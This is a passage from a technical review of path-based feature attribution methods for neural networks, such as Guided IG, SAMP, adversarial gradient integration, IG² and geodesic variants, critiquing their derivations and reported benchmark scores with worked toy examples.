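where $\bar a$ is the mean attribution, which completeness fixes. Of $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and $(0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$ it prefers the first. To make the search manageable, Zhang and colleagues consider only paths on which each pixel changes once, in some order. That still leaves too many to try. They therefore assume that the attributions along a path behave like independent random steps, which would allow the algorithm to maximise them one at a time. In $F = x_1 x_2$ the attribution of the second feature depends entirely on what the first has already done, so the assumption is a strong one. They acknowledge that they have not investigated how close the greedy path comes to the best one.

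The two rules behave very differently on the toy functions. For the product, starting from $(0.01, 0)$, the basic form of SAMP moves $x_2$ first and gives $(0.99, 0.01)$, whereas Guided IG gives $(0, 1)$. For the function with a bump at $(1,0)$, SAMP moves $x_1$ first, over the peak, and gives $(4, -3)$. This attribution has a variance of 12.25, compared with 0.25 for the plain answer $(1, 0)$. The Concentration Principle therefore favours large attributions of opposite sign that cancel, which $\ell_{\text{noise}}$ penalises.

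Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report gains for SAMP too. They computed deletion and insertion scores on 100 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50. They divided the network's logit by its value for the full photograph, so the scores can exceed 1. SAMP++ is a version of SAMP that limits the size of each step and averages the gradient over recent steps.

| Method | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | DiffID |
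|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.197 | 0.725 | 0.528 |
| Blur IG | 0.261 | 0.712 | 0.451 |
| Guided IG | 0.167 | 0.699 | 0.532 |
| SAMP | 0.154 | 0.984 | 0.830 |
| SAMP++ | 0.145 | 1.116 | 0.971 |

In this comparison Guided IG is no better than integrated gradients overall, since it gains about as much on deletion as it loses on insertion. On CIFAR-10 it did worse on both. It also scored lower in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC, another set of annotated photographs, with 72.8% hits against 76.3% for integrated gradients. The pointing game uses only the pixel with the highest attribution, so this result is compatible with a better localisation AUC, but it is a reason not to treat the original tables as conclusive.

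Guided IG puts off steep directions and SAMP heads for the steepest ascent, yet both can beat the straight line. This suggests that beating the straight line doesn't confirm the theory behind a path. If Guided IG helps because it puts off steep directions, SAMP ought to do badly. One explanation is that the two rules did well on different tests, and that SAMP's test closely resembles its own procedure. The insertion score rewards an ordering of pixels that raises the output as fast as possible, and SAMP builds its path by looking for such an ordering.

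Other results from Zhang and colleagues support this. SAMP normally adds the attributions of two runs, one from the baseline to the photograph and one in reverse. The run towards the photograph gives the best insertion score when used alone, 1.330, and the run away from it gives the best deletion score, 0.108. The baselines matter as much as the direction. By default, the run away from the photograph ends at a black image and the run towards it starts from a blurred one, as in the deletion and insertion tests. In a version with finer steps, replacing the blurred image with a black one worsened the deletion score from 0.218 to 0.254 and lowered the insertion score from 1.130 to 0.779, not far above the 0.725 of integrated gradients.

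## Adversarial gradient integration and related counterfactual paths

Guided IG is designed to keep its path away from adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough for the network to assign them to another class. Adversarial gradient integration (AGI) starts its path at such an image. Pan, Li and Zhu proposed AGI in 2021 in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* because they saw no rigorous reason to prefer a black, blurred or noisy baseline. They argue that an adversarial example avoids this problem because the original image and the network determine it.

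### Walking towards a false class

Suppose a photograph shows a koala and the network labels it correctly. AGI picks a false class, such as "polecat", and changes the photograph step by step until "polecat" becomes the network's top prediction. Write $f^t$ for the probability of the true class and $f^i$ for that of the false class. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradients of $f^t$ and $f^i$ at the current image $x$.
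2. Set the step to $d = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f^i(x))$. Every pixel moves by the same amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the false class.
3. Subtract $\frac{\partial f^t}{\partial x_j}\, d_j$ from the attribution of each pixel $j$.
4. Move to $x + d$, and stop if the network now predicts class $i$.

The attribution has a minus sign because the search runs from the photograph to the adversarial example, while the path integral runs in the opposite direction. If a step lowers a pixel's value by 0.05 and the gradient of the koala output with respect to that pixel is 0.4, the pixel's attribution increases by 0.02.

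Pan and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 and allow at most 20 steps. ImageNet has 999 false classes for each photograph, so they draw 20 at random and add up the resulting maps. That can take 800 gradients, two for each step. One photograph took about 15 seconds on an InceptionV3 network, though they say searching for all the classes in parallel brings this below one second.

Adversarial gradient integration (AGI) uses the sign of the gradient because raw gradient ascent can get stuck before it reaches the false class. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ABE*, give the more formal reason that, if no feature may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the signed step produces, to a first approximation, the largest possible change in output. The signed step also means that a pixel's attribution doesn't depend on its brightness, so black pixels can receive credit. For a photograph of an Indian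 elephant in shadow, AGI highlighted the dark body, which integrated gradients from a black baseline had missed.

### Why this class rather than that one

With a black baseline, integrated gradients measures how much each pixel contributes to the network's koala score being higher for the photograph than for a black image. AGI measures how much each pixel helps separate "koala" from a particular alternative class. When Pan and colleagues used "toilet tissue" as the false class for a koala in a tree, the map highlighted only the animal. With "polecat", it also highlighted part of the tree trunk. They suggest that the trunk helps the network because koalas live in trees and polecats don't. This is plausible, but the evidence is one photograph, and they did not remove the trunk to see whether "polecat" became more likely.

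To get from these comparisons back to an explanation of "koala" itself, they start from the fact that the class probabilities sum to 1. The gradients of all the classes therefore sum to zero, which gives

$$\nabla f^t(x) = -\sum_{i \neq t} \nabla f^i(x).$$

From this they assume that summing the maps over all false classes explains the classification as a whole. The equation holds at any single image, but the searches for different classes visit different images after the first step. The signed steps also change how the classes are weighted. In the equation, a class with a tiny probability usually has a tiny gradient and contributes little, whereas in AGI every false class moves the pixels by the full $\varepsilon$. "Toilet tissue" can therefore shape the koala's map as much as a class that the network might confuse with a koala.

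Sundararajan and colleagues ruled out this kind of starting point in 2017, with their example of the altered microscope picture, because the attributions would partly reflect the tampering. AGI's adversarial example still looks like a koala, so the attributions show how the tampering changed the koala probability. That is reasonable to measure if the goal is to learn how the network separates two classes near this photograph. But the same pixels may not explain why the network recognised a koala, because the changes that fool a network most easily need not involve the features it normally relies on.

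### The feature-space argument

Pan and colleagues also give a geometric reason for the path. They argue that a path should be as short as possible, since a detour may pick up information that belongs to other comparisons. In their view, this length should be measured in feature space, the space of activations $\varphi(x)$ in the network's penultimate layer, rather than in pixels. The last layer is usually linear, so the score of class $i$ before the softmax is $w \cdot \varphi(x)$, where $w$ is a fixed list of weights. The gradient of this score with respect to the features is $w$ everywhere, so steepest ascent in feature space would follow a straight line. They conclude that backpropagating the gradient to the pixels gives the corresponding curve in input space.

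The last step doesn't follow. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pixels is $J^{\top} w$. A small step of size $\eta$ in that direction changes the features by

$$\Delta\varphi \approx J\,(\eta J^{\top} w) = \eta\, J J^{\top} w .$$

This is parallel to $w$ only if $w$ is an eigenvector of $JJ^{\top}$, which ordinary training does not ensure. $J$ also changes from image to image, so the direction usually changes along the path.

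Suppose a network has two inputs, features $\varphi = (x_1, 3x_2)$ and score $w \cdot \varphi$, with $w = (1,1)$. The input gradient is $(1,3)$, and a step along it changes the features in the direction $(1,9)$, which is 39 degrees from $w$. Raising the score by 10 this way requires a path of length 9.1 in feature space, compared with 7.1 along $w$. A step along the sign of the gradient changes the features in the direction $(1,3)$, which is 27 degrees from $w$.

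AGI also follows the gradient of the class probability rather than that of the score before the softmax. With more than two classes, the probability's gradient in feature space changes direction as the probabilities shift, so the argument's assumption of a constant gradient field fails too. AGI's path does move quickly toward the false class, but the claim that it is the shortest path in feature space is not true in general.

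### Two classes leave no negative evidence

In a network with only two classes, AGI can never give a feature a negative attribution. Pan and colleagues don't mention this, but it follows from their algorithm. The two probabilities sum to 1, so $\nabla f^i = -\nabla f^t$, and the amount that each step adds to feature $j$ is

$$-\frac{\partial f^t}{\partial x_j}\, d_j = -\frac{\partial f^t}{\partial x_j}\;\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(-\frac{\partial f^t}{\partial x_j}\right) = \varepsilon \left|\frac{\partial f^t}{\partial x_j}\right| \;\ge\; 0 .$$

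For example, let the probability of the predicted class be $f^t = \sigma(2x_1 - x_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and take the input $(1,1)$. Raising $x_2$ lowers this probability. Integrated gradients from $(0,0)$ gives attributions of $(0.46, -0.23)$. With small steps, AGI lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$ until the prediction flips at about $(0.67, 1.33)$, and gives $(0.15, 0.08)$. Both pairs sum to 0.23 because the output is one half both at $(0,0)$ and where the prediction flips. AGI gives $x_2$ a positive attribution because raising it further would help to flip the prediction. The AGI attributions also have the same 2 to 1 ratio for every input that this model assigns to the class, including inputs where $x_2$ is zero.

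This matters for binary classifiers, such as a network that detects a disease. A doctor reading an AGI map of a positive result can see which pixels the output is sensitive to, but not which of them counted against the diagnosis.

With more classes, a pixel can receive a negative attribution if changing it moves both probabilities in the same direction. But the tendency towards positive values remains. If the steps followed the raw gradients instead of their signs, the first steps towards all the false classes would together contribute

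$$-\frac{\partial f^t}{\partial x_j}\sum_{i\neq t}\frac{\partial f^i}{\partial x_j} = \left(\frac{\partial f^t}{\partial x_j}\right)^{2}.$$

Near the photograph, then, AGI resembles a measure of sensitivity more than a tally of evidence for and against the class.

### Insertion, deletion and the missing comparison

Pan and colleagues used insertion and deletion scores on 1,000 ImageNet images to compare AGI with integrated gradients from a black baseline and with the plain gradient at each image.

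| Method | Insertion, InceptionV3 | Deletion, InceptionV3 | Insertion, ResNet152 | Deletion, ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.294 | 0.032 | 0.262 | 0.030 |
| Plain gradient | 0.537 | 0.036 | 0.407 | 0.056 |
| AGI, 1 false class | 0.408 | 0.043 | 0.405 | 0.044 |
| AGI, 10 false classes | 0.532 | 0.046 | 0.489 | 0.056 |
| AGI, 20 false classes | 0.561 | 0.048 | 0.503 | 0.060 |

AGI with 20 classes nearly doubles the insertion score of integrated gradients on both networks. On InceptionV3, though, the plain gradient achieves most of this gain with one gradient computation, while AGI may need hundreds. The plain gradient also outperforms AGI with 10 classes there. On ResNet152, AGI's lead over the plain gradient is larger.

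On deletion, AGI does worse than integrated gradients, scoring 0.048 against 0.032 on InceptionV3. Pan and colleagues reply that all these scores are small, and that very small deletion scores are less informative because removing a few pixels can itself act like an adversarial attack. They have a point, since deleting scattered pixels leaves dots that may confuse a network wherever they fall. But their insertion test adds scattered pixels to a blank image, which is just as unnatural. If this effect improves integrated gradients' deletion score, it probably also worsens its insertion score. AGI's deletion score also gets steadily worse on both networks as the number of classes grows, which looks more like a real trade-off than noise.

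They also replaced AGI's curved path with a straight line from the same adversarial examples. The heatmaps became more scattered, which they take as evidence that an unsuitable path causes the scatter, but they show only pictures and give no scores. The closest comparison with scores is between AGI and a boundary-based method that finishes its adversarial search first and then integrates along a straight line. Zhu and colleagues report insertion scores on Inception-v3 of 0.484 for that method and 0.572 for AGI, with similar deletion scores. This is consistent with the curve helping, but the two methods differ in more than the shape of the path.

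AGI passed two sanity checks of whether a map depends on the network and the label. Its heatmap changed markedly when Pan and colleagues randomised the network's weights, and again when they randomised the label. Guided backpropagation, an older method that passes only positive signals back through the network, failed the label test. The paper shows one example of each test. Passing rules out that AGI merely traces edges, but a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent what the network uses.

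### Nearby images without a curved path

Two years later, the three researchers who had proposed AGI and two colleagues criticised its path in *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2023). They object that a slightly different starting point can send an adversarial search along a completely different path, and that nothing guarantees the chosen path is best. Their method, NeFLAG, uses no path. It takes a small sphere around the photograph and keeps the points where moving outwards lowers the output. Those points lie in the direction of the decision boundary, where the prediction would change.

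To find such a point, the algorithm starts from a random $\tilde x$ on the sphere and repeats the update

$$\tilde x \leftarrow x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla f(\tilde x)\big).$$

NeFLAG then multiplies the gradient at $\tilde x$ by $x - \tilde x$, feature by feature, and sums these products over several random starts. If the last update leaves the gradient's signs unchanged, each product is $\varepsilon$ times the absolute value of that feature's gradient, so NeFLAG shares AGI's tendency towards positive attributions. Its derivation also requires a sphere, because other shapes would distort the result even for a linear model, but the signed update puts $\tilde x$ at the corner of a cube.

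Even so, NeFLAG scored well on 5,000 ImageNet images. With a single point on InceptionV3, its insertion score was 0.544 and its deletion score was 0.048, both better than the 0.480 and 0.059 that Li and colleagues measured for AGI. With 20 points, insertion rose to 0.625 but deletion worsened to 0.068, the same trade-off as with AGI's false classes. If gradients from a few nearby images can do this well without any integration, AGI's scores may depend more on where it collects its gradients than on the path connecting them.

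Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, keep the straight line but also move the baseline closer to the photograph. A ReLU network is linear on each of many small regions, and they want an attribution to depend on the input only through the region it falls in, a property called weak dependence. Their example is a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are larger. From a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives $(2.5, 3.5)$ at the input $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(10, 6)$ at $(4,4)$, although both inputs lie where the first feature has three times the weight of the second. A baseline inside the same region gives a ratio of 3 to 1 for both. Yang and colleagues call $(2.5, 3.5)$ misleading, but it correctly accounts for the function's rise from zero, part of which occurs in the other region.

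To find nearby baselines for photographs, the method runs the training images through the network and groups them by their output scores. It then draws 20 baselines from the photograph's own group and computes one gradient at a random point on the line between each baseline and the photograph. For a ResNet-34, it uses seven groups. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an average group would cover about 140 of them, and such different images are very unlikely to share a linear region. The method may work for some other reason, such as avoiding black baselines.

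On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, local path integration scored 0.547 on insertion and 0.257 on deletion with this network, compared with 0.489 and 0.425 for integrated gradients. AGI came close to local path integration, with 0.531 and 0.278, although Yang and colleagues ran it with only one false class. The plain gradient had a far better deletion score, 0.175, although they say that local path integration consistently outperforms all related methods.

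### Moving towards a real image of another class

AGI pushes the photograph towards a class label. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, push it towards an actual image of another class, which they call the reference. They change the photograph $x$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$\big\lVert \varphi(x+\delta) - \varphi(x^r)\big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $x^r$ is the reference, $\delta$ is the accumulated change and $\varphi$ again stands for the activations in the penultimate layer. The images along the descent form the path, and the last one is the baseline. Each step's contribution to a pixel's attribution is the product of two gradients, that of the class score and that of the distance to the reference. A pixel receives a lot of credit only if it affects both. The name IG² refers to this product.

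The method targets a point in feature space more directly than AGI does, but its path there isn't straight either, because the same matrix $JJ^{\top}$ distorts each step. It also doesn't require the change to be small, so Zhuo and Ge don't regard the result as a standard adversarial attack. They claim that the baseline stays close to realistic images of the other class, but the objective only requires the baseline's features to match the reference, and an image can meet that requirement without looking realistic.

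The function $y = \max(x_1, x_2 - 1)$ at the input $(3,3)$ illustrates the IG² path. The straight line from $(0,0)$ gives $x_2$ no credit, because $x_1$ is the larger term all the way. The IG² path first lowers $x_1$ to 2, then lowers both features together until it reaches $(0,1)$, so $x_2$ also receives credit. But the second part of this path runs along the kink where the two terms are equal and the function has no gradient. This is the gap in the completeness proof that Lerma and Lucas described. If the steps zigzag across the kink, the formula gives $x_1$ an attribution of 3 and $x_2$ an attribution of 2. These sum to 5, although the output changes by only 3, and smaller steps don't remove the discrepancy.

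On ImageNet with an Inception-v3 network, IG² had a localisation AUC of 0.805, compared with 0.599 for Guided IG and 0.536 for integrated gradients with a black baseline. Expected IG, which integrates along straight lines from the same kind of reference images that IG² uses, reached 0.666. On an insertion test, IG² scored 0.656, Expected IG 0.557, Guided IG 0.545 and integrated gradients 0.476. IG² and Expected IG were practically tied on deletion, at 0.115 and 0.116.

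Zhuo and Ge tested the path and the baseline separately, which is unusual. They used a network that classifies patterns of faulty chips on maps of silicon wafers, where experts have marked the fault.

| Baseline | Path | Localisation AUC | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Straight | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.061 |
| Training images | Straight | 0.810 | 0.777 | 0.053 |
| IG² baseline | Straight | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.041 |
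| IG² baseline | Guided IG | 0.781 | 0.819 | 0.037 |
| IG² baseline | IG² | 0.849 | 0.898 | 0.036 |

Changing only the baseline raises localisation by 0.113, and changing the path as well adds just 0.004. Insertion improves mainly because of the path, which adds 0.056, compared with 0.013 from the baseline. Localisation results alone would therefore suggest that the path hardly matters. These results are for one kind of simple image, and Zhuo and Ge did not repeat the test on photographs.

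In a test on a small network with synthetic data, where the effect of each feature can be estimated, the attributions of IG² had a correlation of 0.610 with these effects, against 0.349 for integrated gradients, but Expected IG came close at 0.596. IG² was worse than both on infidelity, which checks the attributions against what happens when features are replaced with noisy values.

The choice of reference changes the explanation, as the choice of false class did for the koala. For photographs with a distracting object, such as a saxophone with its player, references from classes to which the network gave a high probability produced a localisation AUC of 0.905, compared with 0.864 for random references. For objects on a plain background, random references did better, with an AUC of 0.781 compared with 0.755. The choice also matters for text. In a question about the name of a Protestant revolt,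 the word "name" stood out less when the references were questions about people or places, since the answer to such a question can also be a name.

To reduce this dependence, Zhuo and Ge average over about ten references, which requires about 20 times as many gradients as integrated gradients needs. They present IG² as the first path method in which both the path and the baseline depend on the model. AGI already had that property in 2021, and they do not compare IG² with AGI.

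### Other adversarial searches as paths

Zhu and colleagues' ABE framework treats all of these methods as one procedure. Any rule can be used to choose the next image, and ABE multiplies each step by the gradient and sums the results. Zhu and colleagues argue that completeness then holds for every rule, but they treat a first-order approximation as exact in their proof, so the steps have to be small. Several of the same researchers had earlier designed two such rules, MFABA and AttEXplore. MFABA follows a basic adversarial search towards the decision boundary. AttEXplore varies the model's parameters and the image's frequency content during the search to find changes that would also fool other networks.

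MFABA scored nearly the same as the plain gradient in these tests. On Inception-v3 it scored 0.539 on insertion and 0.064 on deletion, compared with 0.533 and 0.063 for the plain gradient. The two were equally close on ResNet-50 and VGG16. AttEXplore did better, with 0.619 and 0.044 on Inception-v3. It beat AGI on deletion for all five image networks and on insertion for four. Iterative Search Attribution, which alternates between gradient ascent and descent, had the highest insertion score on Inception-v3, 0.723, but its deletion score of 0.067 was worse than the plain gradient's.

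The advantage only partly extended to text. On two review datasets and two text networks, AttEXplore's deletion scores ranged from 0.363 to 0.632, worse than the 0.095 to 0.122 of integrated gradients. Its insertion scores were clearly higher on only one of the datasets. If the deletion test replaces words with zeros, it favors integrated gradients, because that method's baseline is also zeros.

In *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced AttEXplore's search with attacks that are better at fooling several networks, and reported an average improvement of 7.57%. They reason that such attacks explore decision boundaries more broadly and reveal features that remain important across models. But an attribution is supposed to explain one particular network, including behaviour that no other network shares. A search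 that favours changes that fool many networks may find features that are useful for the task in general and miss a flaw specific to the one being explained.

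## Paths that stay close to realistic inputs

The straight line and Guided IG both pass through images unlike any in the training data, such as a dimmed photograph or a black canvas with some pixels filled in. Training does little to constrain the network on such images, so their gradients may reveal little about how it recognises a goldfish. *Denoising Diffusion Path* (2024) argues that this drift from the training data makes the noise worse and that work on alternative paths has overlooked it. This criticism also applies to Guided IG, although Kapishnikov and colleagues had hoped their method would avoid samples from "anomalous regions".

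Kim and colleagues state this complaint geometrically in their 2026 paper on manifold-aligned Guided IG. They assume that realistic images form a thin curved surface, the data manifold, within the space of all possible images. Moving along this surface changes many pixels together, as when a dog turns its head. Guided IG changes some pixels and leaves their neighbours alone, so its steps generally point off the surface. Kim and colleagues prove that a small step leaves the surface if the part of the step pointing off it is too large for the surface's curvature to account for. However, the proof starts from a realistic image, and Guided IG usually starts from a black one. They also add up the off-surface parts of the steps to get an upper limit on the total drift from the surface. The true drift can be smaller, and it is zero at the end of the path, where the path reaches the photograph.

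They also used LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look, to measure how far the images along each path are from the original photograph. Across 100 ImageNet photographs, Guided IG's images were further away in the middle of the path than their own method's. This is weak evidence about realism, as they partly acknowledge. If the photograph showed a dog, a realistic picture of a different dog would be further from it than a slightly corrupted copy.

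### Points between words

The objection to straight-line paths is easiest to see in text. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, so the vocabulary is a set of separate points in a mostly empty space. To measure how much the word "good" in a film review contributes to the model's prediction, integrated gradients typically follows a straight line from the embedding of a padding symbol to that of "good". The points in between generally don't match any word's embedding, and the model never received them in training.

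Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path towards real words. Their algorithm works backwards from the word to the padding symbol:

1. Choose an anchor from the nearest neighbours of the current word.
2. Compare each of the anchor's numbers with those of the current word and the baseline. Keep the number if it lies between them. Otherwise, take the current word's number and move it $1/m$ of the way to the baseline, where $m$ is the number of steps.
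3. Add the corrected point to the path and search again from the anchor.

Suppose the current word is $(0.8, 0.4)$, the baseline is $(0,0)$, $m$ is 10 and the anchor is $(0.5, 0.7)$. The anchor's first coordinate, 0.5, lies between 0 and 0.8, so it stays. Its second, 0.7, is outside the range from 0 to 0.4, so the algorithm replaces it with $0.4 - 0.04 = 0.36$. This adds the point $(0.5, 0.36)$ to the path, which is close to a word but isn't one. One version picks the anchor that needs the smallest correction, and another picks the anchor with the most coordinates already in range.

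For a DistilBERT network on the SST2 film reviews, the average distance from the path to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.227. The log-odds score, which measures how far the log-probability of the prediction falls when the top 20% of words are blanked out, improved from −0.950 to −1.259 (lower is better). Sanyal and Ren report that, across three networks and three sets of reviews, their method beat the alternatives on every measure in eight of nine settings. Their tables are a little less favourable, since with BERT on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, for example, a Shapley-based method did better when only the top words were kept.

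It is less clear that closeness to real words caused the improvement. Choosing anchors at random from the whole vocabulary took the IMDB score from −0.446 to −0.834, and the best version reached only −0.878. Sanyal and Ren interpret this as support for staying near words, but they don't report how near the random paths came. The correlation between closeness and the log-odds score averaged 0.32 and was negative in one setting. Inserting midpoints along the same path made the integral more accurate, cutting the completeness error from 4.9% to 1.9%, and barely changed the distance to real words, but the score worsened from −1.259 to −1.181.

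A path made of real words can still pass through sentences that mean something else. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) raises this objection and moves one word at a time along a straight line, keeping the rest of the sentence fixed. The model then sees almost the whole original sentence at every step, although the moving word still passes through points that aren't words. The attributions also no longer have to sum to the change in output. For $F = x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, with a baseline of zero, each feature gets 1, for a total of 2, but the output rises by only 1. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) return to a bent path near real words and report better scores than existing methods on almost all measures for sentiment and question answering.

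### Moving through the codes of a generative model

Photographs have no vocabulary from which to pick intermediate points, so a generative model can produce them instead. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder $E$, which compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers called a code, and a decoder $D$, which turns a code back into an image. The codes form the model's latent space. Decoding points along a path between two codes tends to give more plausible images than fading one picture into another.

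Enhanced IG, developed in 2020 for models of RNA splicing, uses this idea. Kim and colleagues implement it as a straight line between the codes of the baseline and the input. Manifold IG, from 2024, replaces that line with a geodesic, the shortest path between two points under a chosen way of measuring length. Here the length of a path of codes $z(t)$ is the distance that the decoded image travels in pixel space:

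$$L(z) = \int_0^1 \left\lVert \frac{d}{dt} D\big(z(t)\big) \right\rVert dt = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot z^{\top} J_D^{\top} J_D\, \dot z}\; dt ,$$

where $J_D$ is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the code.

For example, with two features, the realistic inputs might be the points on a quarter circle, $D(z) = (\cos z, \sin z)$, with the baseline at $(1,0)$ and the input at $(0,1)$. The straight line between them has length 1.41, but its midpoint $(0.5, 0.5)$ is unrealistic because it lies well inside the circle. The geodesic is the arc, which has length 1.57 and passes only through realistic inputs.

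Neither Enhanced IG nor Manifold IG uses the classifier to choose its path, so both can cross places where the output is steep. Kim and colleagues' method applies the Guided IG rule to codes instead of pixels:

1. Encode the baseline and the photograph.
2. Decode the current code, and compute the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to each number in the code.
3. Select the fraction of numbers with the smallest gradients and move each part of the way to its value in the photograph's code.
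4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps. Then form a path from the baseline, the decoded images and the photograph, and add up pixel gradients along it as usual.

The last step jumps from a decoded image to the real photograph, and this jump can be large. Guided IG sets aside pixels that have already reached their target values, but the algorithm as printed doesn't do the same with its numbers. A number whose gradient stays large might therefore never be selected, and its entire change would then happen in the jump. The jump also has to supply every detail that the decoder fails to reproduce.

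Kim and colleagues tested the method on three image collections with three networks each. The table gives DiffID scores averaged over the networks.

| Method | Oxford-IIIT Pet | Oxford 102 Flower | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.416 | 0.250 | 0.195 |
| Guided IG | 0.426 | 0.233 | 0.272 |
| Manifold-aligned Guided IG | 0.495 | 0.299 | 0.308 |

The new method had the best score in eight of the nine settings, and IG² had the best score in the ninth. The guided rule accounts for about two thirds of the gain over the straight line on ImageNet, while nearly all of the gain on the other two datasets comes from moving to codes. Realistic images alone don't seem to be enough, since Enhanced IG and Manifold IG mostly scored below the straight line in the same comparison. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Grad-CAM and methods that directly optimise a mask still do better on ImageNet insertion.

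Their theory assumes a perfect autoencoder, which reproduces every realistic image exactly and can generate nothing else. If attribution quality depended on closeness to this ideal, a VAE that reproduces images more accurately should give better attributions. They tried four VAEs with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

| VAE | Reconstruction error | DiffID |
|---|---|---|
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 0.00247 | 0.233 |
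| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.00275 | 0.264 |
| MAR | 0.00337 | 0.263 |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 0.00353 | 0.254 |

The most accurate VAE gave the worst attributions, scoring below the 0.254 that Guided IG reached without a VAE in the main comparison. Over all networks and collections, the correlation between reconstruction error and DiffID was 0.41. Taken at face value, less accurate VAEs went with better scores. Kim and colleagues suggest that a VAE suits the task if its training images resemble the ones to be explained, and MAR's VAE was trained on ImageNet. This explanation remains a guess because only four VAEs were compared.

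### The slopes that a realistic path still collects

Keeping every image realistic doesn't make every gradient meaningful. At a realistic image, the gradient still includes the output's slope in unrealistic directions, which training leaves largely free. The quarter circle shows what this can do. Compare two models,

$$F_A = x_2, \qquad F_B = x_2 + 3\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1).$$

On the circle the bracket is zero, so the models give the same output for every realistic input. But along the arc, $F_A$ gets attributions of $(0, 1)$ and $F_B$ gets $(-3, 4)$. The contributions from the extra slopes at right angles to the circle cancel in the total, but not in the individual features. In this example, every path between the two points gives the same attributions for each model, so choosing a different path would not help.

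An alternative is to change the gradient itself. Kim et al., in *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI*, use diffusion models to estimate the gradient's projection onto the data manifold, which removes the components perpendicular to it. On the quarter circle, integrating the projected gradient along the arc gives $(1/3, 2/3)$ for both models. This breaks the dummy property, because $x_1$ gets a third of the credit under $F_A$, which doesn't depend on $x_1$. The result can be defended as a description of how the output varies among realistic inputs, since $x_2$ cannot rise on the circle unless $x_1$ falls, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which features the model uses.

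### Geodesics from the classifier's own output

A geodesic can also be computed from the classifier, without a generative model. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, propose Geodesic IG, which treats distances as longer where the network's output is steep, so the path avoids those regions where it can. This addresses unreliable gradients but doesn't ensure that the images along the path are realistic, since the output can also be flat around meaningless images.

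They define the length of a path by how much the output changes along it:

$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \big| \nabla F(\gamma(t)) \cdot \dot\gamma(t) \big|\, dt .$$

This length can't be less than $|F(x) - F(x')|$, and every path on which the output never reverses direction reaches that minimum. So for $x_1x_2$, the straight line and both paths that move one feature at a time are geodesics, although they divide the credit differently. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that geodesics aren't unique where the output is flat, but in this example they aren't unique even where the output rises.

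The definition also doesn't penalise gradients that point sideways. When Salek and Enguehard compute a path, they switch to a different length, which multiplies the full size of the gradient by the distance moved:

$$\tilde L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \lVert \nabla F(\gamma(t)) \rVert\, \lVert \dot\gamma(t) \rVert \, dt .$$

The ridge function, whose gradient along the diagonal is mostly sideways, shows how much this matters:

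| Path | $L$ | $\tilde L$ | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.00 | 5.1 | (3, −2) |
| $x_2$ first, then $x_1$ | 1.04 | 2.0 | (1, 0) |

Under the stated definition, the noisy straight line is a geodesic. Only the second length favours the detour.

Their main theorem fails for the same reason. They claim that the absolute attributions add up to $|F(x)-F(x')|$, a property they call no-cancellation completeness, if and only if the path is a geodesic. For $F = x_1 - x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(3,1)$, every path gives the attributions $(3,-1)$. Their absolute values add up to 4 but the output changes by 2, so no path has the property, even though the straight line is a geodesic. The property would also be undesirable here, because $x_2$ lowers the output and an accurate explanation has to include that.

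With few features, the algorithm samples points from the input space, links each to its nearest neighbours, and gives each link a length according to the gradients along it. A standard shortest-path search then finds the route from baseline to input. Images have too many dimensions for this. There the method starts from the straight line and shifts its points to minimise an energy, in essence

$$E(\gamma) = \sum_i \Big( \lVert \gamma_i - \gamma_i^{0} \rVert + \beta\, \lVert \nabla F(\gamma_i) \rVert \Big),$$

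where $\gamma_i^0$ is the original position of point $i$ and $\beta$ sets how strongly steep places repel the path. (The printed formula has a minus sign before $\beta$, which would attract the path to steep places, contrary to the description.) Salek and Enguehard say that the result only approximates a geodesic.

They tested the energy version of Geodesic IG on 100 photographs from PASCAL VOC, using a ConvNeXt classifier and a black baseline. They scored each method by how much the predicted probability fell when its top-ranked pixels were blanked out. Geodesic IG scored 0.27, compared with 0.21 for integrated gradients, 0.20 for Guided IG and 0.16 for a random ranking. Its 0.06 gain over integrated gradients is slightly larger than the 0.05 gap between integrated gradients and random, but they report no confidence intervals and did not repeat the test on another network. Each image took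 about 14 minutes, against one second for integrated gradients. In a photograph of black jets, Geodesic IG highlighted the jets, while integrated gradients gave them no attribution.

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, draw their geodesic through the network's predictions. It runs from the predicted class probabilities to a uniform distribution, in which every class is equally likely, and this replaces the baseline image as the meaning of "no information". They measure length with the Fisher–Rao metric,

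$$L(p) = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\sum_c \frac{\dot p_c(t)^2}{p_c(t)}}\; dt ,$$

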